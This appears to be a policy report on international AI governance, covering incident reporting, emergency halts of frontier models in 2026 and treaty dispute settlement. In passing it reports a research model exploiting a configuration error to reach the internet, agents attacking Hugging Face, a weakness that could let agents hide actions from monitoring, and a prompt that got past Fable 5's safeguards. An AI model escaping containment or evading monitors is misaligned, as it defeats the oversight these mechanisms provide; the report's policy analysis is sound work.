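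In September, China and the US also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). A working group on the subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and later that month naval officers reviewed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

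Even a fully working bilateral channel would not have helped Australia. Karson and Koh prefer to start with two countries because those two lead in frontier AI and each extra member brings its own agenda. But agents can reach computers in any country, so the other governments would still depend on whatever the developer or its home state chose to tell them.

### Rules for autonomous encounters

The proposed International Autonomous Incidents Agreement would apply the 1972 naval model to military systems that operate without a human at the controls. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* summarises the case for adopting it soon. Armed forces already use AI in combat, for example in Ukraine, but the design of future systems is not yet settled, so rules could still influence it. The agreement could also build on ICAO's work on model regulations for uncrewed aircraft.

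Suppose an uncrewed patrol boat suddenly turns towards another country's destroyer. The destroyer's captain has minutes to decide whether this is an attack, a test of nerves or a software fault. An agreement modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement could require the boat to signal that it is steering itself, keep a minimum distance and never imitate an attack run. Its owner would give notice of risky trials. Designated officers would exchange data after an incident and meet each year to review what had happened.

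The 1972 rules relied on captains who understood them and whose superiors could discipline them. For an autonomous boat, engineers must translate the rules into software and test whether the boat obeys them in conditions the engineers did not foresee. Software can keep a fixed distance more consistently than a tired crew, but a rival that knows the distance can exploit it, for example by repeatedly steering close to force the boat off course.

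A government whose drone fires by mistake also needs to explain this quickly and be believed, but a government that attacked on purpose could give the same explanation. A promise to hand over the drone's logs would make the explanation easier to check, although few armed forces would want to reveal how their drones choose targets. Civilian developers could adopt simpler rules, such as warning network operators before large hacking tests. That might have reduced the confusion when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

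### Reasons to keep quiet

A government or company that reports an incident reveals a weakness and may be blamed for it. South Africa notified the WHO of the omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. A frontier developer has more to lose than a health ministry, because its report could help attackers, frighten customers and provide evidence for a lawsuit.

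A rough calculation shows when reporting makes sense for someone who considers only their own interests. Let R be the cost of reporting, D the cost of being found out after staying silent, and p the chance of being found out. Reporting is the cheaper choice if:

R < p × D

The chance that the Chernobyl accident would be discovered was close to 100% because wind carried radioactive fallout to Sweden. Software incidents can leave much less evidence. If the chance of discovery is only 10%, reporting an incident is the better choice only when the penalty for being caught concealing it is more than ten times the loss from reporting it.

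Treaty drafters can change all three terms. Protecting confidential reports and keeping them separate from decisions about fault lowers R. Similarly, American pilots can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. Heavier fines for concealment raise D. Independent monitoring and protection for whistleblowers raise p, as does the WHO's power to act on unofficial reports and ask the state concerned to verify them.

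Karson and Koh concentrate on lowering R by proposing a voluntary channel that leaves out attribution. Such a channel is easier for Beijing and Washington to accept, and may be the most they will accept for now. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may already have come close to that limit, according to VOA. But a voluntary channel does nothing to raise p or D, so it will work best for incidents that both governments already want to discuss. Cases like the Medicare intrusion, which was embarrassing for the developer and invisible to the victim, need a reporting duty backed by penalties.

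A government that receives a warning can disconnect its own systems and fix the flaw the agent used, but it cannot switch off an agent running on servers in another country.

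## Ordering an emergency halt

Only the company that runs those servers, or a government with authority over that company, can switch the agent off. An *emergency halt* is an order to stop training, running or distributing an AI system at once, before a full inquiry. Whoever gives the order has to act while people still disagree about the facts. Treaty drafters who wanted to create such a power would have to settle six things:

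1. The trigger, meaning the kind of event that allows a halt, such as an agent escaping from a test.
2. The standard of evidence, which could range from a mere possibility to near certainty.
3. Who decides.
4. Who receives the order, which could be a developer, a cloud company or a state.
5. How the recipient carries it out, and how others check that it has.
6. Who reviews the order, and when it ends.

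OpenAI has an internal rule that covers most of this list. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, automated systems monitor its agents for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If an agent appears to have crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false positive. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Unresolved doubt therefore leads to a halt, the reverse of how most regulators work. An international body would struggle to copy this rule because OpenAI's staff can read the agents' records and stop their own computers without anyone else's consent.

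### What an order can stop

A training run is fairly easy to stop because developers save copies of the model during training and can usually resume from the last one, losing little except time. A halt order also has to cover the saved copies, since a partly trained model may already be capable enough to misuse.

A *hosted* model runs on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and customers reach it over the internet. The provider can cut off access within hours, but customers may have built the model into their own software. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for internal tools, sales platforms and other systems that call the suspended models automatically. Some of those systems could fail without a replacement model, so a halt can itself cause damage.

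Revoking an agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it log in to other systems, may be enough to stop it. This is quick and doesn't affect other customers. It fails if the agent has stolen someone else's credentials or is already running copies of itself elsewhere.

A government cannot recall a model's weights once they are published. It can tell hosting sites to remove the files, which may slow their spread, but the useful time to halt an open model is before release.

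Because a model's abilities are hard to predict, Scher and colleagues would set conservative limits in advance instead of planning to pause later. This is a good reason not to rely on emergency halts alone, but halts are still needed because developers can also run into trouble below whatever limit a treaty sets.

### Emergency powers in other fields

The WHO's Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern. He hears from a committee of experts first but makes the decision himself. In July 2022 he declared an emergency over mpox although most of the committee's members had opposed it. After declaring an emergency, he issues temporary recommendations on matters such as travel and trade, which expire after three months unless he renews them.

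States don't have to follow these recommendations. The countries that banned flights from southern Africa over the omicron variant did so against the WHO's advice. The health regulations are therefore a good model for deciding when an emergency begins and ends, but a poor one for making anyone stop. An AI version would have more effect if governments agreed in advance to turn a declaration into orders to their own companies.

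The UN Security Council can give binding orders. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can respond to a threat to peace with provisional measures, sanctions or military force. In July 2006 it demanded that Iran suspend uranium enrichment by the end of August. Iran refused, and the Council imposed its first sanctions only in December, five months after the demand. This is probably the closest precedent for an international order to stop a technical programme.

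A UN Security Council decision to order a halt needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, both have a veto. The Council could plausibly order a halt in a third country if both agreed, but not in the United States or China.

In aviation, states ground aircraft separately. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, China grounded the model on 11 March, the European Union on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. ICAO had no power to ground it. Each government gave orders to its own airlines or closed its own airspace, so none had to wait for the slowest regulator or persuade the United States, where the aircraft was made.

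States could deal with a dangerous AI service in the same way, by ordering companies on their territory to block it. Similarly, the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market, and fine a provider that refuses. But a ban would work less well against AI agents than against aircraft, which can't enter a country unnoticed, because an agent running abroad can still attack computers in a country that has banned it.

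### The halts of 2026

Two companies and one government halted work on frontier AI, or access to it, during 2026. No international body ordered any of the halts below.

| Date | Decided by | What stopped | When it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | US Commerce Department | Foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5; in practice, everyone's | Partly on 26 June; controls lifted on 30 June |
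| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models; its largest planned run | After two weeks; the largest run on 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments; external cyber evaluations | Training environments after several weeks |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 1 October |

OpenAI's August halt began with a very low standard of evidence. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an unreleased model. The company had reached that conclusion the night before, from a few days of test results and the views of experts. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and that it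 had told the US administration voluntarily. By 1 September OpenAI had more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that the model does meet the critical threshold because, with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

OpenAI had already committed to pausing development at the critical level in its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on dangerous capabilities, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). What triggered the pause is still a little unclear. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the company's work on stronger safeguards to both Astra and the attack on Hugging Face, yet the company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that attack. A company can leave the trigger vague,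 but under a treaty, nobody could tell whether a halt should end without knowing what had caused it.

The September halt had a clearer cause. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws this exposed and blocked internet access before it resumed training. The public learned of the restart three weeks later, on 23 October.

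Outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. So OpenAI decided when to stop, what to repair and when the repairs were good enough.

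Anthropic's halt is the least documented of the four. The company disclosed on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

### The order against Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and, for a small group of trusted partners, Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then found a prompt that got around some of Fable's safeguards and led it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to US officials, as Reddie (2026) recounts in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

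At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to deny both models to every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it blocked all users.

The Commerce Department used export-control law to send an *"is informed" letter*, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Lawfare explains that such a letter takes effect immediately because the department can skip the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. The department cited its power to put interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It also cited section 744.22 of the export regulations, which covers items that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including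 China and Russia.

Neither power fits well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that section 744.22 concerns a defined set of countries, whereas the order covered foreigners of every nationality. A more basic problem is that the regulations count giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export only if the company "releases" it. A customer who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or source code. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department had none.

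The department's best reply is probably to point to *distillation*, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If customers can extract a model's abilities that way, access starts to look like a transfer of technology. The Harvard essay questions this argument. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, with a lot of work, but the regulations don't treat showing a foreigner the finished program as an export of this kind.

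The evidence for the suspension was also thin. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards. Anthropic later tested older and weaker models, including some from other companies, and reported that all of them could reproduce the one exploit that had been demonstrated. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is correct, suspending Fable 5 did little to stop attackers, who could have used another model.

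Commerce took 18 days to lift the order. On 26 June, it exempted certain trusted partners, roughly a hundred American institutions by Accascina's count, from the licence requirement for Mythos. Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests. A customer with employees in Canada had sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, before a court would normally have decided such a case.

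Governments can also avoid the legal question by asking a company to restrict a model, since a request needs no statute and leaves the company with nothing to appeal. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

### Proposals for an international power

Rumman Chowdhury proposed a body that could stop the use of a generative AI model altogether, which would give it much more power than the WHO has. But the body could work only if governments made its orders binding on companies in their territory. Otherwise a developer could ignore an order as easily as a state can ignore WHO advice.

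The World Internet Conference prefers joint intervention within a system centred on the UN. A government would find it harder to misuse a power it had to share. But officials would need time to agree, and they might need the consent of the developer's home government.

The draft from Scher and colleagues gives the main role to an Executive Council that initially has only two members, the United States and China, so that it can respond quickly. The council could admit other powerful states later. If a state or other group is working towards superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. Article XII calls the most forceful steps "protective actions".

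Scher and colleagues compare this to past interventions against violations of arms-control agreements, which have included sabotage and bombing. In 1981, Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in an air strike. The Security Council condemned the attack, and some historians think it pushed Iraq towards the larger secret programme that inspectors discovered a decade later.

An attack on a data centre could escalate faster. The same building may serve banks, hospitals and armed forces, and its owner might not be able to tell a limited strike from the start of a war. A target outside the agreement would not have accepted a right to attack it, and some possible targets have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues also concede that a country with a large stock of chips might be able to build superintelligence soon after breaking the agreement, leaving others little time to intervene. They are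 optimistic that strong verification and political will would be enough. But with so little warning, governments would also be under pressure to act on weaker evidence when a mistake would be most dangerous.

### When a halt is worth its cost

A simple rule is to halt if the expected loss from continuing is greater than the cost of stopping:

halt if p × L > C

Here p is the chance that the alarm is right and that halting would prevent the harm, L is the loss if the harm occurs, and C is the cost of the halt. In an invented example, stopping a widely used model for a week costs $350 million, and the feared attack would cause $100 billion of damage. The halt is worth its cost if p is greater than C/L, which is 0.35%, or about 1 in 286.

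This makes false alarms look cheap. Twenty in a year would cost $7 billion, only 7% of the loss from one attack. Halting that often would be worth it if it prevented more than one such attack every 14 years.

In practice, nobody can estimate p that precisely. At a 0.1% chance, the expected loss is $100 million and the model should stay on, but at 1% the expected loss is $1 billion and the model should be turned off. Evaluators working overnight probably couldn't tell those two cases apart. The rule is also a problem when L is very large. If the feared loss is $10 trillion, it justifies a week's halt at odds of about 1 in 29,000, so anyone who could describe a big enough catastrophe could stop almost any model. A treaty would therefore need a minimum standard of evidence as well as the calculation.

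The rule also shows why companies may halt too rarely. Suppose the developer would pay the whole cost of stopping but only 5% of the damage from an attack. If it considered only its own finances, it would wait until p reached 7%, twenty times the best threshold for everyone together. OpenAI stopped in August on weaker evidence than that reasoning might suggest, so finances clearly aren't the only influence. But it had promised in advance to stop, and a company can change that kind of promise.

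### Abuse, false alarms and speed

A government could use a halt to punish a company it dislikes or to help a competitor. Lawfare notes that the US government had tried earlier in 2026 to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", on grounds Lawfare considers legally dubious. That makes it hard to dispel the suspicion that the June order was a reprisal, especially when officials don't explain their evidence in writing, but it doesn't show that the suspicion is right. States would be even more tempted to misuse halts against each other. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, so a rival could gain a good deal by raising repeated alarms.

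Scher and colleagues suggest multilateral controls, a narrow scope and transparency to limit abuse of government powers under their agreement. For emergency orders, an expiry date would also help. If an order lapsed after seven days, officials who wanted to keep it would have to justify it again with better evidence, and the company wouldn't have to negotiate to have it lifted. People who had no part in the original decision should review it within a few days. A slower procedure can later decide whether the halt was justified and whether anyone owes the company money for it.

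A common scale of severity would make false alarms easier to identify. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for techniques that get around a model's safeguards. It would score how much a technique adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon technique is right, the technique would have scored low on at least the first measure. Governments would probably want a scale written by people who don't sell the models, but officials in June could have checked the technique against even an imperfect scale before they acted.

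Independent review and a high standard of evidence take time, and an AI agent can do a lot of damage within hours. One answer is to set a lower standard for shorter halts. A duty officer could stop a system for 72 hours on a credible report, a technical panel could extend that to two weeks, and anything longer would need a vote by states. This would require that the officer can reach the developer directly and that the developer has agreed in advance to obey.

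Narrow orders also need preparation. In the example above, a ban on one group of agents that costs $10 million is worth its cost at a chance of only 0.01%, so officials could use it much more freely than a general shutdown. In June, a narrower order might have required Anthropic to send cybersecurity requests to an older model, as now happens with Fable's blocked requests. But an order that separated users by nationality shut out everyone, because Anthropic could not tell which users it covered. Developers would need to build and test the controls for a partial halt before they release a model.

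## Deciding disputes and findings of violation

After an emergency halt, the company or state that obeyed the order will want to know whether it broke any rules, and so will the government that raised the alarm. People who propose AI institutions often give a single body the job of "settling disputes". That job has three parts: deciding what a rule means, whether a party broke it, and what should happen as a result.

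An invented case under the MIRI draft, which bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, shows why the parts of deciding a dispute need different skills. A developer uses 7 × 10^23 FLOP to adjust a model's weights and another 6 × 10^23 to generate the attempts that reinforcement learning requires. If the attempts count as training, the total is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP and the run was illegal; otherwise it was within the limit. A lawyer could settle that point without inspecting anything, but checking the developer's two figures takes engineers with access to the chips and records. Choosing between a warning, the loss of hardware and sanctions is a political judgement, because other governments would have to carry out the penalty.

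Scher and colleagues favour numerical limits partly to avoid disputes over vaguer wording. This works only if the treaty also defines what to count. Risk categories leave more room for argument. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Canadian think tank CIGI, suggests four tiers, from no coordinated regulation for low-risk AI to prohibition for extreme-risk AI. It lists an adjudication mechanism among the bodies that could run the system, and a developer whose model moved up a tier would have a strong reason to use that mechanism.

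### Bodies that could decide

An agency's permanent staff, or technical secretariat, can usually establish facts fastest because it already has the data. But governments rarely let staff declare a state in breach. They tend to reserve that decision for a council of government representatives, who can commit their countries to a penalty but often vote according to national interest.

An arbitral panel usually has three or five members, appointed for one case, so it can include engineers when the dispute is technical. A standing court has permanent judges and interprets rules more consistently, but it can judge only states that have accepted its authority. A non-compliance committee is a small group of treaty members that asks why a state is failing to comply and tries to help before anyone considers penalties.

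Such bodies have taken anywhere from three weeks to 15 years to reach a decision.

| Case | Start | Decision | Time | What the decision settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board on Iran | June 2003 (staff report) | September 2005 | 27 months | Iran had not complied with its safeguards agreement |
| Qatar's airspace complaint, ICAO and ICJ | October 2017 | July 2020 | 32 months | ICAO's Council could hear the case |
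| Flight MH17, ICAO | March 2022 | May 2025 | 38 months | Russia had broken the aviation convention |
| American complaint over Airbus, WTO | October 2004 | October 2019 | 15 years | The United States could retaliate with tariffs |
| Russia's late phase-out of CFCs, Montreal Protocol | May 1995 | December 1995 | 7 months | Conditions for helping Russia to comply |
| Tanker *Saiga*, law-of-the-sea tribunal | 13 November 1997 | 4 December 1997 | 21 days | Guinea had to release the ship in return for a financial guarantee |

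### A verdict by vote

An Iranian exile group revealed two secret nuclear sites in August 2002. By June 2003, the IAEA's staff had reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities. The agency's Board of 35 member states deplored these breaches that November but avoided the word "non-compliance". Under the IAEA's statute, the Board reports non-compliance to the UN Security Council. Britain, France and Germany were then negotiating with Iran over suspending its enrichment work.

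The IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, after Iran had resumed converting uranium. The vote was 22 to 1 with 12 abstentions, but the Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council. It voted 27 to 3 to do so in February 2006.

So the Board knew many of the relevant facts for about two years before it formally found that they amounted to non-compliance. The delay made room for diplomacy, which may have made it worthwhile, but it also let governments bargain over a finding about past conduct. They bargained over votes as well. In January 2006, the American ambassador in Delhi warned publicly that a nuclear deal with India would fail in Congress if India did not vote against Iran.

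By contrast, when South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium, the Board expressed serious concern but did not find non-compliance. The difference in treatment is defensible because the quantities were tiny and South Korea cooperated. But the statute does not define non-compliance, so a state that is treated more harshly can easily allege bias.

An AI council would have the same difficulty if a finding of violation led automatically to sanctions. Members who opposed the sanctions would have a reason to dispute the facts. It would be safer for independent experts to publish the facts under their own names and for the council to decide only the penalty.

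### States as judges in aviation

Under Article 84 of the Chicago Convention, the ICAO Council decides disputes about the convention that states have failed to settle by negotiation. The 36 governments on the Council also make aviation policy. A member cannot vote on a dispute it is party to. The loser can appeal to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states.

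In June 2017, Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft, and Qatar complained to the Council that October. The four states objected that the dispute was really about Qatar's alleged support for terrorism, which an aviation body had no authority to judge. The Council rejected this objection in 2018 by secret ballot, without giving reasons.

The ICJ upheld the result in two judgments in July 2020. It held that a disagreement about airspace falls under the aviation convention even when it arises from a wider political conflict. The judges also thought that any flaws in the Council's procedure had not made it fundamentally unfair, because the objections concerned objective questions of law. The states reconciled six months later, and the Council never decided whether the closures had been lawful.

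A government accused of hiding AI chips could raise the same objection, arguing that the complaint was really part of a fight over export controls. The Qatar judgments would help answer it. But they took 32 months, and in that time a forbidden model could have had several successors.

The ICAO Council first ruled on the merits of a dispute in May 2025, more than 80 years after states negotiated the convention. ICAO announced that Russia had breached the ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight when a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. Australia and the Netherlands had brought the case in 2022. Russia walked out of the proceedings in 2024, according to RBC-Ukraine (2025), but appealed to the ICJ in September 2025.

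Russia's appeal challenges nearly every part of the Council's decision. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), Russia's main argument is that the convention does not apply during armed conflict. Russia also disputes the standard of proof, the Council's handling of evidence and the conclusion that Russia was responsible. Associated Press' *Russia appeals global aviation agency's decision blaming it for downing MH17* (2025) adds that Moscow alleges "fatal procedural violations". Under the Chicago Convention, an appeal on a matter like this suspends the Council's decision until the judges rule. Drafters of an AI treaty could remove one of these grounds of appeal by specifying the standard of proof in the treaty.

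### A court without judges

The World Trade Organization (WTO) separates the three parts of the job more clearly than ICAO does. A panel, usually of three people, interprets the rules and finds the facts. The Appellate Body was designed to review only the panel's legal interpretations. If the losing member does not comply with the ruling, an arbitrator can calculate how much trade the winning member may restrict in return.

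Under a rule diplomats call *reverse consensus*, a panel's report takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it, so the loser cannot block it by voting against it. However, appointing appeal judges takes ordinary consensus, so a single member can prevent it. The United States blocked new appointments on the grounds that the judges had exceeded their powers and missed their deadlines. Since December 2019, the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals. A government that loses before a panel can now keep the report from taking effect by filing an appeal that the Appellate Body cannot hear. Some members, including the European Union and China, have set up their own arbitration for appeals, but the United States has not joined.

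The World Internet Conference cites WTO dispute settlement as a model of clear rules and transparent processes, and wants binding procedures for AI disputes. It says existing procedures for AI disputes lack authority and timeliness, but the WTO now has both problems. An AI body that copied reverse consensus would also need to keep its seats filled, for example by letting judges stay until their successors arrive or by asking a neutral official to fill a seat after 60 days.

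### Help before punishment

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a gentler procedure. A state that can't meet its obligations despite genuine efforts may report itself. Other members or the secretariat can also raise a case. The Implementation Committee, made up of two states from each of five regions, looks for a solution and sends recommendations to a meeting of all the parties. A state takes no part in drafting the recommendations about itself. The meeting can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the state's rights under the treaty.

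In May 1995, Russia and several neighbouring countries warned that they would miss the deadline for ending their use of CFCs, then common in refrigerators and aerosols. By December, the parties to the Montreal Protocol had linked international funding to a phase-out plan, regular reports and limits on Russian exports. Russia closed its CFC factories at the end of 2000, about five years late, but a court order probably would not have replaced the factories' equipment any faster.

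A committee like this would suit a government that has too few trained inspectors or cannot finish its chip register in time. Governments would also have less to lose by reporting themselves, so they would be more likely to do it. The committee would help much less against a state that is able to comply but secretly chooses not to, which is the case that most worries the drafters of AI treaties.

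### Article XI of the MIRI draft

Under Article XI of the draft, a state that suspects a violation notifies the accused state, the director-general of the draft's technical body and the Executive Council. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. Scher and colleagues adapted the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for clarification. They halved that limit because digital technology moves quickly, and they think even five days may be too long.

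If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the complaining state can ask the Executive Council to help adjudicate it and can request a *challenge inspection*, a visit to a suspected site. The Council may have the technical body collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. After finding a violation, the Council can order extra monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective actions.

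One council would therefore interpret the rules, find the facts and choose the penalty. Its initial members, the United States and China, would make all proactive decisions by consensus. Article XI does not bar the accused from taking part in the decision, so either country could veto a finding against itself and the inspection that might provide the proof. Excluding the accused would leave the other member, probably the accuser, as the only judge.

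A country outside the Council has the opposite problem. If the United States and China agreed that it had broken the rules, it would have no vote and could join the Council's deliberations only by invitation. The technical body offers limited protection because the Council appoints and can recall that body's director-general.

Under the chemical convention that inspired the draft, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41 states on the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that vote. No state had requested such an inspection by 2025, so nobody knows how well the rule would work in a serious dispute. The rule still fits an AI treaty better than a veto does. The two governments could agree that an inspection proceeds unless both object, and that a panel with one expert from each side and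 three from other countries decides what the inspectors found.

A Cold War case shows how a dispute between two powers can unfold without a judge. In 1983, American satellites spotted a Soviet radar station near Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The two governments had a joint commission for such complaints, but it had no power to rule on them. The Soviet government admitted the violation only in 1989.

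The veto would also weaken control over the use of force. Under the draft, the Council reviews each protective action and may respond if it was unnecessary or disproportionate. But if the United States bombed a data centre, it could veto a finding that it had acted wrongly.

### What five days allow

Article XI sets deadlines for the accused state's reply but none for the Council's ruling. Scher and colleagues nevertheless hope the procedure will be quick enough for states to wait for a ruling before they take protective actions.

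Some technical evidence could be ready within five days. If inspectors divided a declared run of nearly 10^24 FLOP into 1,000 equal segments and repeated 59 at random, they would have a 95% chance of catching a false record when 5% of the records are false. Repeating those segments would take about 5.9 × 10^22 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s would finish in about 41 hours, but 16 H100s would take three and a half months. Meeting the five-day deadline is therefore realistic only if the inspectors already have a large computer available and the developer has kept good records. This method would not work for an undeclared run, because the inspectors would have no records to check.

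Inspectors may also arrive too late to stop a violation. The accused has five days to reply to a complaint, and the host state has 24 hours to admit inspectors after the Council calls for a challenge inspection. If the accused used all five days, inspectors would enter on about day six even if the Council agreed at once. A hidden run of 10^24 FLOP on 10,000 H100s takes about three days, so it could begin on the day of the complaint and finish before the reply was due.

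A five-day deadline is thus too long to prevent harm and probably too short for a fair verdict. The accused government may have to get information from a private company, hire its own experts and answer evidence it has never seen. A treaty could set separate deadlines for separate decisions. Within hours, the accused would have to preserve its records and saved models and, if the danger were serious enough, accept a short halt. Experts would have a few weeks to report on the facts, and penalties would follow only after a hearing. Governments may obey an early order more readily if it does not imply guilt.

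The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea offers a model for quick rulings. In the *Saiga* case, its tribunal decided within three weeks whether Guinea had to free a detained tanker, and dealt with the legality of the arrest in a separate case. *Paul Nemitz speech at the AI International Accord Roundtable* recommends the convention as a model for AI because states agreed on binding rules for an ocean that was still largely unexplored. They also created a court and a dispute system, which Nemitz thinks work fairly well.

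That is true of many cases, but less so of those involving the two leading AI powers. The United States has never joined the convention. China belongs to it, but refused to take part when the Philippines brought an arbitration over the South China Sea in 2013. The arbitrators ruled without China in 2016, but it rejected the award and they could not make it comply.

### Companies as parties

Only states can bring cases before the ICJ, so a developer that objects to a measure normally depends on its government to bring one. The government is unlikely to help if it agrees with the measure or doesn't want to use up diplomatic favours on one company. If the government itself gave the order, as with Fable 5, the company's main remedy is a domestic court.

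Gutierrez (2024), in *Coordination, Cooperation, Urgency*, proposes an arbitration board that would hear developers directly when they contested an alert about their systems. Alongside it, a forum of member states would decide by supermajority, so no single government could veto the rules. Gutierrez also suggests that the international body could certify or deputise public institutions and private organisations to enforce the rules. This makes a right of appeal more important, since a developer might face an order from an organisation that its own government does not control.

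Gutierrez's alerts are based on Interpol's red notices. People named in a red notice can ask an independent commission to delete it, and the commission generally has nine months to decide after it accepts a request. An AI model under an alert might be obsolete by then, even if its developer won the challenge. A better limit for AI alerts might be two weeks, with the alert lapsing if the board hasn't decided by then.

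Letting companies bring cases also has drawbacks. Under many investment treaties, a foreign company can take a government to arbitration over rules that reduce the value of its business. Philip Morris brought such a case against Australia's plain packaging for cigarettes in 2011. Australia won in 2015, but New Zealand had delayed its own packaging law while it waited for the outcome. Frontier developers could afford many such cases, and a small AI agency might avoid issuing justified orders for fear of them.

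The law of the sea again provides a compromise. Companies with contracts to mine the deep seabed can bring certain disputes over those contracts before a special chamber of the tribunal, but they cannot challenge the convention. An AI developer could similarly be allowed to contest an order's scope and the facts behind it, but not the treaty's limits. The World Internet Conference proposes opening dispute procedures also to researchers and the public, who might instead complain that an agency had failed to act.

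Individuals could also be prosecuted. Opinio Juris' *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025) recommends studying the International Criminal Court, which tries people instead of states, though it does not present the court as best practice. Scher and colleagues suggest exploring whether deliberately trying to develop superintelligence at humanity's expense could count as a crime against humanity. But neither the United States nor China belongs to the court, and a criminal conviction requires stronger proof than an order to switch off chips.

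### Evidence the accused cannot see

The best evidence of a hidden data centre may come from a spy or an intercepted message. The government that has this evidence will want a finding of violation without having to reveal its source. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives, so those judging a third country could have evidence that it had never seen. The technical body may disclose whistleblowers' identities only when strictly necessary. An accused state that doesn't know who made a claim can't easily show that the person had a grudge or had never worked at the site.

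The IAEA faced this problem with Iran. In 2008, it reported that it had received much of the material on Iran's alleged weapons studies only in electronic form and was not authorised to give Iran copies. Iran called the material forged. Without copies, Iran could not answer the allegations in detail, and it also had an excuse not to try.

Evidence of a violation can be forged. In February 2003, the United States gave the IAEA documents that supposedly showed Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. By 7 March, the agency had established that they were not authentic. It could do so because it had the documents themselves. An intelligence service's summary would not have been enough.

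In 2001, the UN Security Council froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman suspected of supporting al-Qaeda, without showing him the evidence. The EU's highest court annulled the European measures against him in 2008, partly for that reason. The Security Council then created an independent ombudsperson to review whether people should stay on the sanctions list. If the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off after 60 days unless the committee of states that manages the list unanimously decides to keep it or a member refers the case to the full Council. The remedy is partial because the ombudsperson cannot force a government to share classified files.

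Some national courts use *special advocates*, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and challenge it on behalf of the accused. Once they have seen it, they generally can't discuss it with the accused, so they may miss an innocent explanation that only an engineer at the site could give. In an AI case, they would need technical advisers with the same clearance.

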